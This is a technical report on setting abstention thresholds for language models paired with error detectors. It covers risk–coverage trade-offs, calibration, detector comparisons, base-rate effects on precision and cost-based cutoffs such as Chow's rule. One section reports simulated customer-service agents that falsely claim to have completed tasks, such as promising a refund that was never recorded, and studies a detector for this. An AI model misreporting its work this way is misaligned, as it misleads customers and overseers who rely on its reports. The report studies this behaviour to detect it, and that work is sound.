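# Choosing abstention thresholds for language models deployed with error detectors

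## What an abstention threshold controls

A large language model will answer almost any question fluently, but some of its answers are wrong. A developer who wants fewer errors to reach users can pair the model with an error detector, which is any method that scores how likely an answer is to be wrong. The score may come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, the agreement among several sampled answers, or a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. An abstention threshold is a cutoff on that score. The system shows answers that score below the cutoff. It withholds the others, shows them with a warning, or passes them to a person.

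The choice of when to abstain predates language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the machine reading of printed characters, which poor printing and noisy devices can corrupt, as a problem in statistical decision theory. Such a machine can reject a character instead of guessing, and Chow asked which characters it should reject. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, credit Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 as among the earliest on the subject. They give the problem its modern form, in which a classifier is paired with a separate function that selects which inputs it will answer, and there is a trade-off between how many inputs the pair answers and how often it errs. Their theorems assume that some available classifier makes no mistakes, which is not true of any language model,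 but their definitions don't need that assumption, and work on language models uses them today.

### One query through the system

An abstention threshold controls which of a model's drafts people see, but doesn't change the drafts' content. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant for the daily transfer limit on a student account, and the model drafts the answer "2,000 euros". The detector takes the question and the draft and returns an error score, s = 0.31. This is above the bank's threshold, τ = 0.25, so the system abstains and either tells the customer that the assistant is unsure or passes the question to a member of staff. If the bank had set τ to 0.35, the customer would have seen the draft.

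Here, a higher s always means the answer is more likely to be wrong, and the system answers when s is below τ. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) use the same direction in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. Many other papers use a confidence score, where a higher value means the answer is more likely to be right and the system answers above the cutoff, so it helps to check the direction before comparing published thresholds.

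Drafting an answer first and judging it afterwards is one design among several. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this selective answering and contrasts it with abstention training, which teaches the model when to decline. A model trained this way comes with one rate of answering. When Zhang and colleagues retrained such a model with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed, whereas an operator can set an external threshold anywhere. In a third design, described in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train a model to decide, before attempting an answer, whether to solve a query or delegate it, which avoids generating drafts that nobody will read.

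### The four outcomes

Each draft is either right or wrong, and the system either shows it or withholds it. That gives four outcomes.

| | System answers (s below τ) | System abstains (s at or above τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is correct | Correct answer shown | False alarm |
| Draft is wrong | Missed error | Error caught |

Two ratios describe the result. Coverage is the share of queries that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers that it shows:

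coverage = (correct shown + missed errors) / all queries

selective risk = missed errors / (correct shown + missed errors)

Coverage is P(s < τ), and selective risk is P(wrong | s < τ). The base error rate μ is the error rate the system would have if it answered every query, which is the number of missed and caught errors divided by the number of queries. A threshold applied to a given stream of queries yields a single pair of coverage and selective risk, called its operating point.

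El-Yaniv and Wiener stress that coverage and risk are properties of an unknown distribution of queries, so a deployer can only estimate them from a sample. Estimating coverage requires only the scores, which the system logs anyway, but estimating selective risk requires someone to grade answers. The graded examples used to choose τ form the calibration set, which must not overlap with the training data for the model or detector, or with the final test data.

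False alarms are even harder to count, because someone must grade drafts that no user saw. A common shortcut is to label the question instead of the draft. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, lists an over-conservativeness score, which is the share of questions the model should have answered on which it abstained. This score counts such an abstention against the system even if the withheld draft was wrong, whereas the definition in the table above counts it as a caught error.

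### A running example

In this illustrative example, which later sections reuse, a system receives 10,000 queries. Its detector sorts the drafts into five bands, from A, with the lowest error scores, to E, with the highest. The last four columns show the results if the system answers the queries in each row's band and every band above it in the table.

| Band | Answers | Errors | Error rate in band | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors caught | False alarms |
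|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 100 | 2% | 50% | 2.0% | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| B | 2,000 | 160 | 8% | 70% | 3.7% | 1,090 | 1,910 |
| C | 1,500 | 300 | 20% | 85% | 6.6% | 790 | 710 |
| D | 1,000 | 440 | 44% | 95% | 10.5% | 350 | 150 |
| E | 500 | 350 | 70% | 100% | 13.5% | 0 | 0 |

With no threshold, the system makes 1,350 errors, a base error rate of 13.5%. If it declines bands D and E, it withholds 15% of its drafts, including 790 of those errors (more than half) and 710 correct answers. Answering only band A lowers the selective risk to 2.0%, but three in four abstentions are then false alarms.

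Selective risk is an average over all the answers the system shows, so it understates the error rate among the last answers let in. At 85% coverage it is 6.6%, but one in five answers from band C is wrong. Extending coverage from 70% to 85% means showing 1,500 more answers, of which 1,200 are right and 300 are wrong. A deployer deciding whether to extend coverage should look at those counts, because the change in selective risk from 3.7% to 6.6% makes the extra answers look much safer than they are.

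Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible τ gives the risk–coverage curve. In the example, risk rises from 2.0% at half coverage to 13.5% at full coverage. A detector that scored answers at random would give a flat line at 13.5%, since the answers it accepted would be no better than the rest. Real curves lie between this line and the curve for a perfect ordering, which places every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes this perfect ordering. If a model is right 86.5% of the time, a detector that ordered its answers perfectly would accept no errors until coverage passed 86.5%.

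A single number is a poor substitute for the curve. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Of all questions, the first answers 0.05% wrongly and 4.95% correctly, while the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. The first therefore looks safer and the second more useful, but neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain. A fair test would compare them at equal coverage, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

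Researchers often summarise a risk-coverage curve by the area beneath it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that this area is the expected risk if someone picked the target coverage uniformly at random. Deployers don't choose coverage that way, so someone who intends to answer 85% of queries should care about the risk near 85% coverage, where a detector with a smaller area can still be worse.

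### Ranking answers and estimating probabilities

A detector can rank answers well by how likely they are to be wrong without giving accurate probabilities of error, and the reverse is also possible. Calibrated scores can be read as probabilities, so about one in ten of the answers scored 0.1 is wrong.

The running example shows how much a detector's calibration and ranking can differ in quality. A detector that gives every one of the 10,000 drafts a score of 0.135 is perfectly calibrated, because 13.5% of the drafts are wrong, but it is useless because any threshold shows either all of them or none. Another detector might rank the drafts exactly as in the table but report half the true probability of error, so that band D averages 0.22 instead of 0.44. The curve would be unchanged, and every operating point in the table would still be achievable. But a deployer who set τ at 0.3, intending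 to stop before band D, would show most of that band, including several hundred errors.

Rabanser and Papernot prove that any order-preserving recalibration of the scores leaves the same answers accepted at each level of coverage, so accuracy at that coverage doesn't change. Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction, can change the order slightly. In their tests on image classifiers, it clearly improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged. Histogram binning, which rounds scores into a few groups, can make selective performance worse because a threshold can't separate answers with tied scores.

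Early practice relied only on the order in which a system rejected inputs. When NIST, the US standards institute, compared character-recognition systems, it drew curves of error rate against rejection rate. Participants could submit a list of rejected characters, which gave one point on the curve, or a file of confidence scores, which gave the whole curve because the scores determined the order of rejection.

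Calibration matters when someone chooses τ by reading the score as a probability of error instead of counting errors on graded examples. If the score is calibrated, setting τ = 0.1 means requiring a 90% chance of being correct, which is a confidence target of t = 1 − τ. If it is not calibrated, the formula gives the wrong threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes using separate thresholds for different classes.

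Coverage can also mislead, because a model can attempt about the right number of queries but often choose the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues trained a model that could solve 81.8% of its mathematics queries and chose to attempt 82.4%. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions to attempt or delegate were correct, because it attempted many queries it could not solve and delegated many that it could. An operator watching only coverage would have missed these errors. A different training method raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8%.

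### Doubt and safety are separate grounds for declining

In this report, abstention means withholding an answer because it may be wrong. Declining a request the model could answer well, because the answer would be dangerous, invade someone's privacy, or break a policy, is a refusal. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for both and list three grounds for it: the query has no clear answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or a reply would conflict with human values. The narrower sense is more useful for setting a threshold.

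Refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals for safety can look the same to a user. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares them using 213 matched sets of prompts. One template asks how to find the phone number of a named target. The model should decline if the target is fictional, because there is no number to find, and if the target is a real private person, because it ought not to help. In the six models studied, the average shift in activations between a prompt the model should decline and its answerable counterpart pointed in similar directions for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement. The two kinds were still distinguishable. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge-based ones with 80–86% accuracy, but one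 trained on knowledge-based refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy.

For someone choosing τ, the overlap between safety refusals and abstentions mostly affects how responses are counted. Counting every "I can't help with that" as an abstention understates coverage, and changing the threshold won't recover queries that a safety policy blocked. The overlap matters more to developers who train the model itself to abstain. When Son and colleagues trained models first for safety and then for knowledge, general ability dropped substantially, while the reverse order preserved it. An external threshold doesn't change the model's weights or any safety training in them.

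### Three ways to fix the threshold

Nothing so far picks out a point on the curve. Franc and colleagues set out three ways of doing so.

- Minimise expected cost. The deployer puts a price on a wrong answer and a price on an abstention, and Chow's rule turns the two prices into a cutoff.
- Cap the selective risk. The deployer names the highest acceptable error rate, α, and takes the greatest coverage that respects it, ideally with a statistical guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener give a limit of 2% as their example. In the table that means answering band A and declining half of all queries.
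- Fix the share of abstentions. If staff can take over 1,500 queries in every 10,000, the system answers bands A to C and accepts a selective risk of 6.6%.

Franc and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier formal definition of the fixed-coverage version, though Chow had already named the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate as an alternative criterion in his 1957 abstract. Their main result is that all three versions lead to the same kind of strategy. The system answers queries whose probability of error is below a cutoff and, when many answers tie exactly at the cutoff, shows a random fraction of them. Ranking the queries correctly by probability of error is enough to build this strategy, and the three versions differ only in where they set the cutoff.

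A cap on selective risk is therefore a different number from the threshold that achieves it. Suppose the cap in the running example is 5% and all the answers in band C have the same score. Bands A and B together have a selective risk of 3.7%, so the system can also show 600 of the 1,500 answers in band C, chosen at random, before the average reaches 5%. The cutoff then lies at an error probability of 20%, four times the cap, and coverage is 76%.

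A deployer can use any one of the three methods but cannot, in general, impose two limits at once. With this model and this detector, no threshold keeps selective risk under 5% while answering 85% of queries. Meeting both limits would require a model that makes fewer errors or a detector that separates errors from correct answers more reliably.

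## How the detector's quality limits the choice

The evidence used to compute the error score determines which operating points a deployer can achieve. That evidence can come from token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, internal activations or the model's evaluation of its own draft.

### From draft to score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one as it goes. The cheapest detector averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities over the L tokens of the answer:

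s = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token)

The detector gives a high score to an answer made of improbable tokens. The model already computes token probabilities when it generates the answer, so the detector needs no extra model runs, though the deployer needs an interface that returns the probabilities. But uncertainty about wording raises the score just as uncertainty about facts does. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one fact may still split it among five phrasings, which makes each phrasing less probable.

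Semantic entropy avoids this by measuring how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, have the model answer each question ten more times, with more randomness than in the original draft. A smaller language model then groups the answers that imply each other. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the score is

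s = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

If all ten answers have the same meaning, the score is 0. If seven share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, the score is 0.80. If all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. Computing the score requires ten extra generations per query, plus the comparisons.

Self-verification gives the question and the draft answer back to the same model and prompts it to say whether the answer is true or false. The detector sets s = 1 − P(True), where P(True) is the probability that the next token is "True". This takes one more pass through the model, or much more computation if the model reasons before answering.

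A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes the vector of activations h from one layer of the model and returns

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Fitting w and b requires a set of graded answers. Phillips and colleagues used 700 for each model and dataset. Once fitted, the probe takes almost no compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a deployer who rents a closed model doesn't have. Their probe reads the activations just before the first word of the answer, so a system could abstain before generating an answer.

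### What AUROC and AURC leave out

Researchers usually summarise how well a detector ranks answers by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall (the share of errors caught) against the false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers withheld) at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores, 1 for a perfect ranking, and 0.86 in the running example.

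No kind of detector reliably achieves the highest AUROC. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with tasks ranging from trivia to code. On one small Llama model, the average AUROC was about 0.66 for each of three groups: methods that read only text, methods that use token probabilities and methods that read activations. Scores varied more within a group, where one method based on activations averaged 0.75 and another 0.57. Asking the model to state its confidence in words averaged only 0.58, while methods that compared repeated samples reached 0.68 to 0.69. Repeated sampling consistently required the most computation, and it helped less on question answering than on reasoning and code.

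The best detector for one model may not be the best for another. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), a simple measure of word overlap between samples beat semantic entropy on one 3-billion-parameter model and lost to it on another. But each result rested on only 5 to 12 correct answers, and the differences were within the statistical noise. A deployer who compares detectors on a small graded sample will also have trouble telling real differences from noise.

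Even an accurate AUROC averages over all thresholds, and the deployer will use only one. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested two detectors on names, dates and other details in long answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, had an AUROC of 0.712, and semantic entropy had 0.714. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, token entropy caught 30% of the errors and semantic entropy caught 39%.

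A detector can perform much worse at strict thresholds than its average performance suggests. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) examined a model trained to flag answers that aren't supported by their source documents. At its default threshold, the model caught 82.9% of unsupported answers but also flagged 17.3% of supported ones. When false alarms were limited to 1% of supported answers, it caught only 35.4% of unsupported ones. Letting a detector reason before giving its verdict raised its overall accuracy but usually lowered its recall at the 1% limit. Reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong, so the scores no longer separated mistaken flags from correct ones as well. Averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning kept most of the advantages of both.

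AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is also an average, and lower is better. It depends on the quality of both the detector and the model. With random scores, AURC equals the base error rate μ, and with a perfect ranking it equals μ + (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ). A perfect detector on a model that is wrong half the time therefore has an AURC of 0.153, which is worse than the 0.135 that random scores get on the running example's model. Phillips and colleagues correct for this by reporting how much the AURC exceeds that of a perfect ranking.

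### When the model checks its own answers

Two detectors' risk–coverage curves cross in an experiment from *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026), which tested self-verification on five small open models. One benchmark was ARC-Challenge, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The model scored each option by the probability of its tokens, picked the best, and then judged whether its choice was correct. Phalod compared this verdict with two scores that need no second pass, the average and the sum of the log-probabilities of an option's tokens. The table gives the results for Qwen-7B.

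| Score | AUROC | AURC | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability | 0.555 | 0.364 | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Self-verification | 0.886 | 0.143 | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| Summed probability | 0.753 | 0.154 | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |

Self-verification cut the error rate at 80% coverage to 27.1%, from 36.9% with the averaged probability, and made a 10% error rate possible while answering nearly half the questions. However, the averaged probability is a weak baseline, barely better than random. The summed probability had a lower error rate than self-verification at 80% coverage and did not need the extra pass, despite its lower AUROC and slightly worse AURC. Some of that lead probably comes from better answers rather than better detection, because the summed probability also selects its own answers. A deployer who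 must answer four in five questions would choose the summed probability, and one who can decline half would choose self-verification.

Self-verification was weaker on the second benchmark, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For Qwen-7B, it reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 44.4% to 39.5%, while the summed probability reduced it to 37.5%. For TinyLlama, AUROC fell from 0.562 with the averaged probability to 0.363 with self-verification, which is worse than chance, so a threshold on this score would tend to withhold correct answers before wrong ones. On Qwen-1.5B, rewording the verification prompt raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but miss a falsehood it has learned, though the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to establish this. In some settings, self-verification improved the ranking but made the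 scores less well calibrated.

### Errors that the model repeats

A detector that relies on disagreement among sampled answers can't catch an error that the model makes every time. In one example from *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026), a sportsman's sport was football, but all three sampled answers were "baseball". Across four models and three sets of factual questions, errors in which one repeated answer dominated the samples made up between 16% and 77% of all errors, depending mostly on the model. A score based on disagreement separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.55, compared with 0.80 to 0.96 for the errors that varied. Part of that gap is built in, because Darshan and colleagues used agreement both to sort the errors and to score them. With other measures of variation, the gap shrank but remained in every setting.

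These errors limit how far a threshold can reduce selective risk. An answer that the model repeats ten times has a semantic entropy of 0 whether it is right or wrong, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score. If every answer in band A of the running example had a score of 0, the deployer could not get the error rate below 2% by moving the threshold, however much coverage they gave up.

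Phillips and colleagues found such a floor on the error rate when they tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical questions. For each target error rate, they chose the threshold on a calibration set and measured the actual error rate on a test set. With Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions, detectors based on entropy or token probabilities could not get below 15% error at any useful coverage. At strict targets, the actual error rate stayed well above the target.

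To fix this, they added a probe trained to predict whether the answer is correct. Among answers with zero entropy, the probe often gave higher error scores to the wrong ones. A second logistic regression combined the two scores. For Ministral on the biomedical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced the average gap between the target and actual error rates from 7.1 to 6.1 percentage points. Adding it to the averaged token probability reduced the gap from 18.7 to 7.0 points.

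The combination helped in most of their tests, but for Qwen on the same biomedical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy slightly improved the risk–coverage curve while widening the average gap from 19.7 to 38.9 points. A better ranking therefore didn't guarantee that the chosen threshold would meet its target. The calibration and test sets held only about 150 questions each, so some of these differences may be noise, and larger models may behave differently. Another option is to combine token probabilities with semantic entropy, since they tend to miss different errors, but *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that consistently confident errors are still difficult to identify with both.

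### Precision depends on the base error rate

Recall and the false-alarm rate don't reveal how many of the withheld answers are wrong. That share is the detector's precision, and it depends on how often the model errs in the first place:

precision = recall × μ / (recall × μ + false-alarm rate × (1 − μ))

Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and withholds 10% of correct answers. The table shows its results on 10,000 queries at three base error rates, the middle of which is the rate from the running example.

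| Base error rate μ | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,400 | 700 | 77% | 69% | 8.7% |
| 13.5% | 1,080 | 865 | 56% | 81% | 3.4% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% | 89% | 0.5% |

When the model is wrong 30% of the time, most of the withheld answers are wrong, but when it is wrong 2% of the time, six in seven of them are correct. The detector has the same recall, false-alarm rate and AUROC in every row, and only the model's error rate μ changes. For this detector, precision (the share of withheld answers that are wrong) drops below one half once μ is under 11%.

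The effect matters more as models improve. If 2% of answers are wrong, a detector with 80% recall needs a false-alarm rate of 1.6% to reach even 50% precision, which is in the strict range where Chegini and colleagues saw recall fall sharply. The remaining errors may also be harder to find, since Obeso and colleagues' probes did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. A detector with low precision can still be useful if errors are serious enough to justify withholding seven answers to stop one error.

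*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same effect in security. When attacks made up 2% of cases, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 7.6%.

Precision measured on a benchmark doesn't transfer to a deployment with a different base error rate. Researchers often balance their test sets so that half the answers are wrong. Obeso and colleagues did this for their short trivia questions, and they also kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on that set, but real traffic also includes questions that the model gets right only some of the time. Deployers can estimate precision more realistically from their own base error rate and the recall and false-alarm rates measured on their own queries.

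### Long answers

A medical or legal answer may contain dozens of claims, most of them right, so a single score for the whole text is of limited use. Obeso and colleagues score entities such as names, dates and citations. They had a language model with web search label which entities in a long answer were supported, then used those labels to train a probe that scores each token as the answering model writes it. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

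On long factual answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and detected 65% of the unsupported entities at a 10% false-alarm rate. A version that also trains small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90 and 72%. Those additions can alter what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues recommend penalising such changes during training. Self-verification, which they ran on sentences, had AUROCs of 0.81–0.89 on short answers but 0.58–0.68 on long ones.

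The labels contain errors. In a test with planted mistakes, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities as unsupported. The probe can also miss a false statement, such as one that names the wrong senator as a treaty's opponent, because every entity in it is real.

False alarms accumulate over a long answer. Suppose an answer contains 20 correct entities and the detector has a 10% chance of flagging each one, independently of the others. A rule that withholds the whole answer at the first flag would block 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, of such answers, even though they contain no mistakes. Lowering that to 10% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per entity. The alternative is to mark or remove only the flagged detail, which leaves a less specific answer. Because wrong tokens are a small share of a response, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection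 in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends plotting precision against recall, which shows the effect of false alarms more directly than AUROC.

On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping at the first flag, so the system abandoned an answer as soon as any token's score passed 0.5. The Llama model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, while the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. The rule cut wrong answers from 55% to 9% of all questions, but it also cut correct answers by more than half, from 21% to 10%.

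### Agents that falsely report success

For an agent that acts through software tools, the most damaging wrong answer may be a false claim that it has finished the task. It might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of one. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls this false success and studied it in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight families of models. 616 of the 1,730 failed runs ended with the agent claiming to have completed the task.

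Advani trained a detector on counts of words and word pairs in the agents' text to tell false successes from real ones. Flagging the 10% of runs with the highest scores caught 72% of the false successes, but half of the flags were wrong. The best model judge, a language model that read each run's record and decided whether the agent had succeeded, caught 13% at the same flagging rate. The detector took about a millisecond per run, and the judge took about four seconds.

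The comparison between 72% and 13% exaggerates the difference, because the two methods were tested at different base rates. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs and 45% of the judge's. At a base rate of 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could catch no more than 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the base rate, and the detector still leads by 0.83 to 0.64. The judges tended to treat confident closing language, which is very common in false successes, as evidence of completion.

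The detector is also less useful where false successes are rare. In the telecom runs, where a simulated user could check the agent's work, there were only 15 false successes and 3,608 real ones. If the detector kept the same recall and false-alarm rate there, about 95% of its flags would be false. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review, and suggests that high-stakes uses will probably need to check the agent's claim directly against the state of the system the agent was meant to change.

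## Setting the threshold from the costs of errors and abstentions

If a deployer can say how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, the threshold follows from a short calculation. Let e be the cost of showing a wrong answer, c the cost of abstaining, and p the probability that a draft is wrong. Suppose for now that a correct answer costs nothing. Showing the draft then has an expected cost of p × e, while withholding it costs c whether it was right or wrong. Showing it is cheaper when

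p × e < c, which means p < c/e.

This is Chow's rule. If the error score is calibrated, s equals p and the deployer sets τ = c/e. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold does as well for a language-model agent that must act on its own prediction or escalate to a person. The paper writes the rule as a confidence target, t = 1 − c/e.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so we can set c = 1 and measure costs in abstentions. The table gives each policy's total cost in the running example for four values of e.

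| Bands answered | Errors shown | Abstentions | e = 2 | e = 10 | e = 25 | e = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A | 100 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 6,000 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| A–B | 260 | 3,000 | 3,520 | 5,600 | 9,500 | 29,000 |
| A–C | 560 | 1,500 | 2,620 | 7,100 | 15,500 | 57,500 |
| A–D | 1,000 | 500 | 2,500 | 10,500 | 25,500 | 100,500 |
| A–E | 1,350 | 0 | 2,700 | 13,500 | 33,750 | 135,000 |

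At e = 2 the cutoff is 0.5, so the system answers bands A to D, at a cost of 2,500. At e = 10 the cutoff is 0.1 and the best policy is to answer only A and B, at a cost of 5,600. At e = 25 the system answers only A, at a cost of 7,500. At e = 100 it answers nothing, at a cost of 10,000, because even band A answers are wrong 2% of the time and the cutoff is 1%.

Using the wrong ratio can raise costs substantially. A deployer who assumes e = 2 when the true figure is 10 shows bands A to D and incurs a cost of 10,500 instead of 5,600, which is more than the cost of never answering. Assuming 10 when the true figure is 2 raises the cost from 2,500 to 3,520. Smaller mistakes matter much less. Any ratio between 5 and 12.5 leads to the same choice of A and B, and even with finer scores, a slightly wrong cutoff affects only queries for which answering and abstaining cost nearly the same.

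### The value of a correct answer

A correct answer usually has some value, v. Showing a draft then brings (1 − p)v − pe on average, and abstaining brings −c, so the system should answer when

p < (c + v)/(e + v).

With c = 1 and e = 10, a value of v = 2 raises the cutoff from 0.10 to 0.25, which makes band C worth answering. The same formula gives the cutoff implied by a training reward. A common scheme gives a model +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so v = 1, e = 1 and c = 0, and the cutoff is 0.5. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this cutoff stays the same regardless of how hard the questions are.

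The formula applies when an abstention leaves the user without an answer. If a member of staff answers instead, the user still gets v after an abstention and loses it only after an error, so the cutoff becomes c/(e + v), or 0.083 in the example. A higher v therefore raises the cutoff when nobody else can answer and lowers it when somebody can. To avoid confusion, a deployer can measure the costs of errors and abstentions as losses relative to a correct answer and use Chow's original formula.

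### The treatment threshold in medicine

Medicine has the same rule under another name. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), which equals

H/(H + B) = harm/(harm + benefit).

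B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. In abstention, the disease corresponds to a wrong draft and treatment to withholding the draft. Withholding a correct draft does harm c, so H = c. Withholding a wrong one prevents harm e but still does harm c, so B = e − c. The threshold H/(H + B) is then c/(c + e − c), or c/e.

The translation also explains why papers describe the same cutoff with different ratios. A cutoff of 10% means that an error costs ten times as much as an abstention. Medical papers describe this cutoff as nine to one because they compare the benefit of abstaining when the answer would be wrong (10 − 1 = 9) with the harm of abstaining when it would be right (1).

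Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of testing first, which gives two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. A language model system can similarly run a second, more expensive check on doubtful drafts. Suppose the check costs 0.1, catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers, whatever the first score was. With c = 1 and e = 10, checking a draft and abstaining if the check flags it has an expected cost of 0.2 + 2.7p. This is lower than the cost of answering outright (10p) when p is above 2.7%, and lower than that of abstaining (1) when p is below 30%. In the running example, the system would answer band A, check B and C, and withhold D and E. The total cost would fall from 5,600 to about 4,440.

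### What happens after an abstention

The value of c depends on where the query goes after the model abstains. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a single reward for abstaining, whether the query goes to a human expert or a more capable model. These options have different costs, and both the expert and the model can make errors.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, set the cost of a deferral at the price of the review plus the reviewer's error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. If a review costs h and the reviewer is wrong at rate r, then c = h + r × e, and the cutoff becomes h/e + r. This changes the result at e = 100, where the best policy was to answer nothing. With reviewers who are wrong 5% of the time, the cutoff rises from 1% to 6%, and the system should answer band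 A, because the model makes fewer mistakes there than the reviewers do. (Reviewers may do worse than their average on the drafts a detector sends them, in which case the cutoff should be higher still.)

The same paper also derives a break-even price for review, which is the error cost that deferral saves divided by the number of deferrals. In the running example at e = 10, deferring bands C to E instead of answering everything prevents 1,090 errors with 3,000 reviews, so review would appear worthwhile at any price up to 3.6. But this is an average over the three bands. In band C, five reviews prevent one error, so each review is worth at most 2. At a price of 3, the deployer should review only bands D and E.

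The same formula applies when doubtful queries are passed to a slower, stronger model, with h as the second model's fee and delay and r as its error rate. But if errors are costly, it may be better to use the stronger model for every query. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compared the two arrangements on difficult mathematics questions. Using the large model alone was usually better once an error cost as little as $0.10. The arrangement with Llama 3.1 405B as the first model was an exception. Although Llama performed comparatively poorly alone, passing its uncertain queries to the large model beat using the large model alone at costs of up to $10,000 per error. Zellinger and Thomson connect this result to how well the first model's uncertainty can be measured.

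If nobody takes over the query, c is what the user loses by not getting an answer, including the answer's value and the effort of looking elsewhere.

### When the scores are not probabilities

Chow's rule requires scores that are accurate near the cutoff, but elsewhere they only have to be on the correct side of it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that if rejecting costs a fifth as much as an error, the system only needs to know whether a label is more than 80% likely to be right. It accepts the label whether that probability is 88% or 96%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the requirement when it objects that the rule needs exact knowledge of the probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

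Error scores are often inaccurate near the cutoff as well. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested the rule on 47,837 support tickets that a system had to route to one of eight queues. Sending a ticket to a human cost 1 and misrouting it cost 5, so the formula gives a cutoff of 0.20. The table shows the measured cost of several cutoffs for a simple word-based classifier whose confidence was converted into an error score.

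| τ | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 15.3% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 7.9% | 0.510 |
| 0.40 | 70.5% | 5.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.30 | 60.1% | 3.2% | 0.494 |
| 0.20 | 48.7% | 1.8% | 0.556 |
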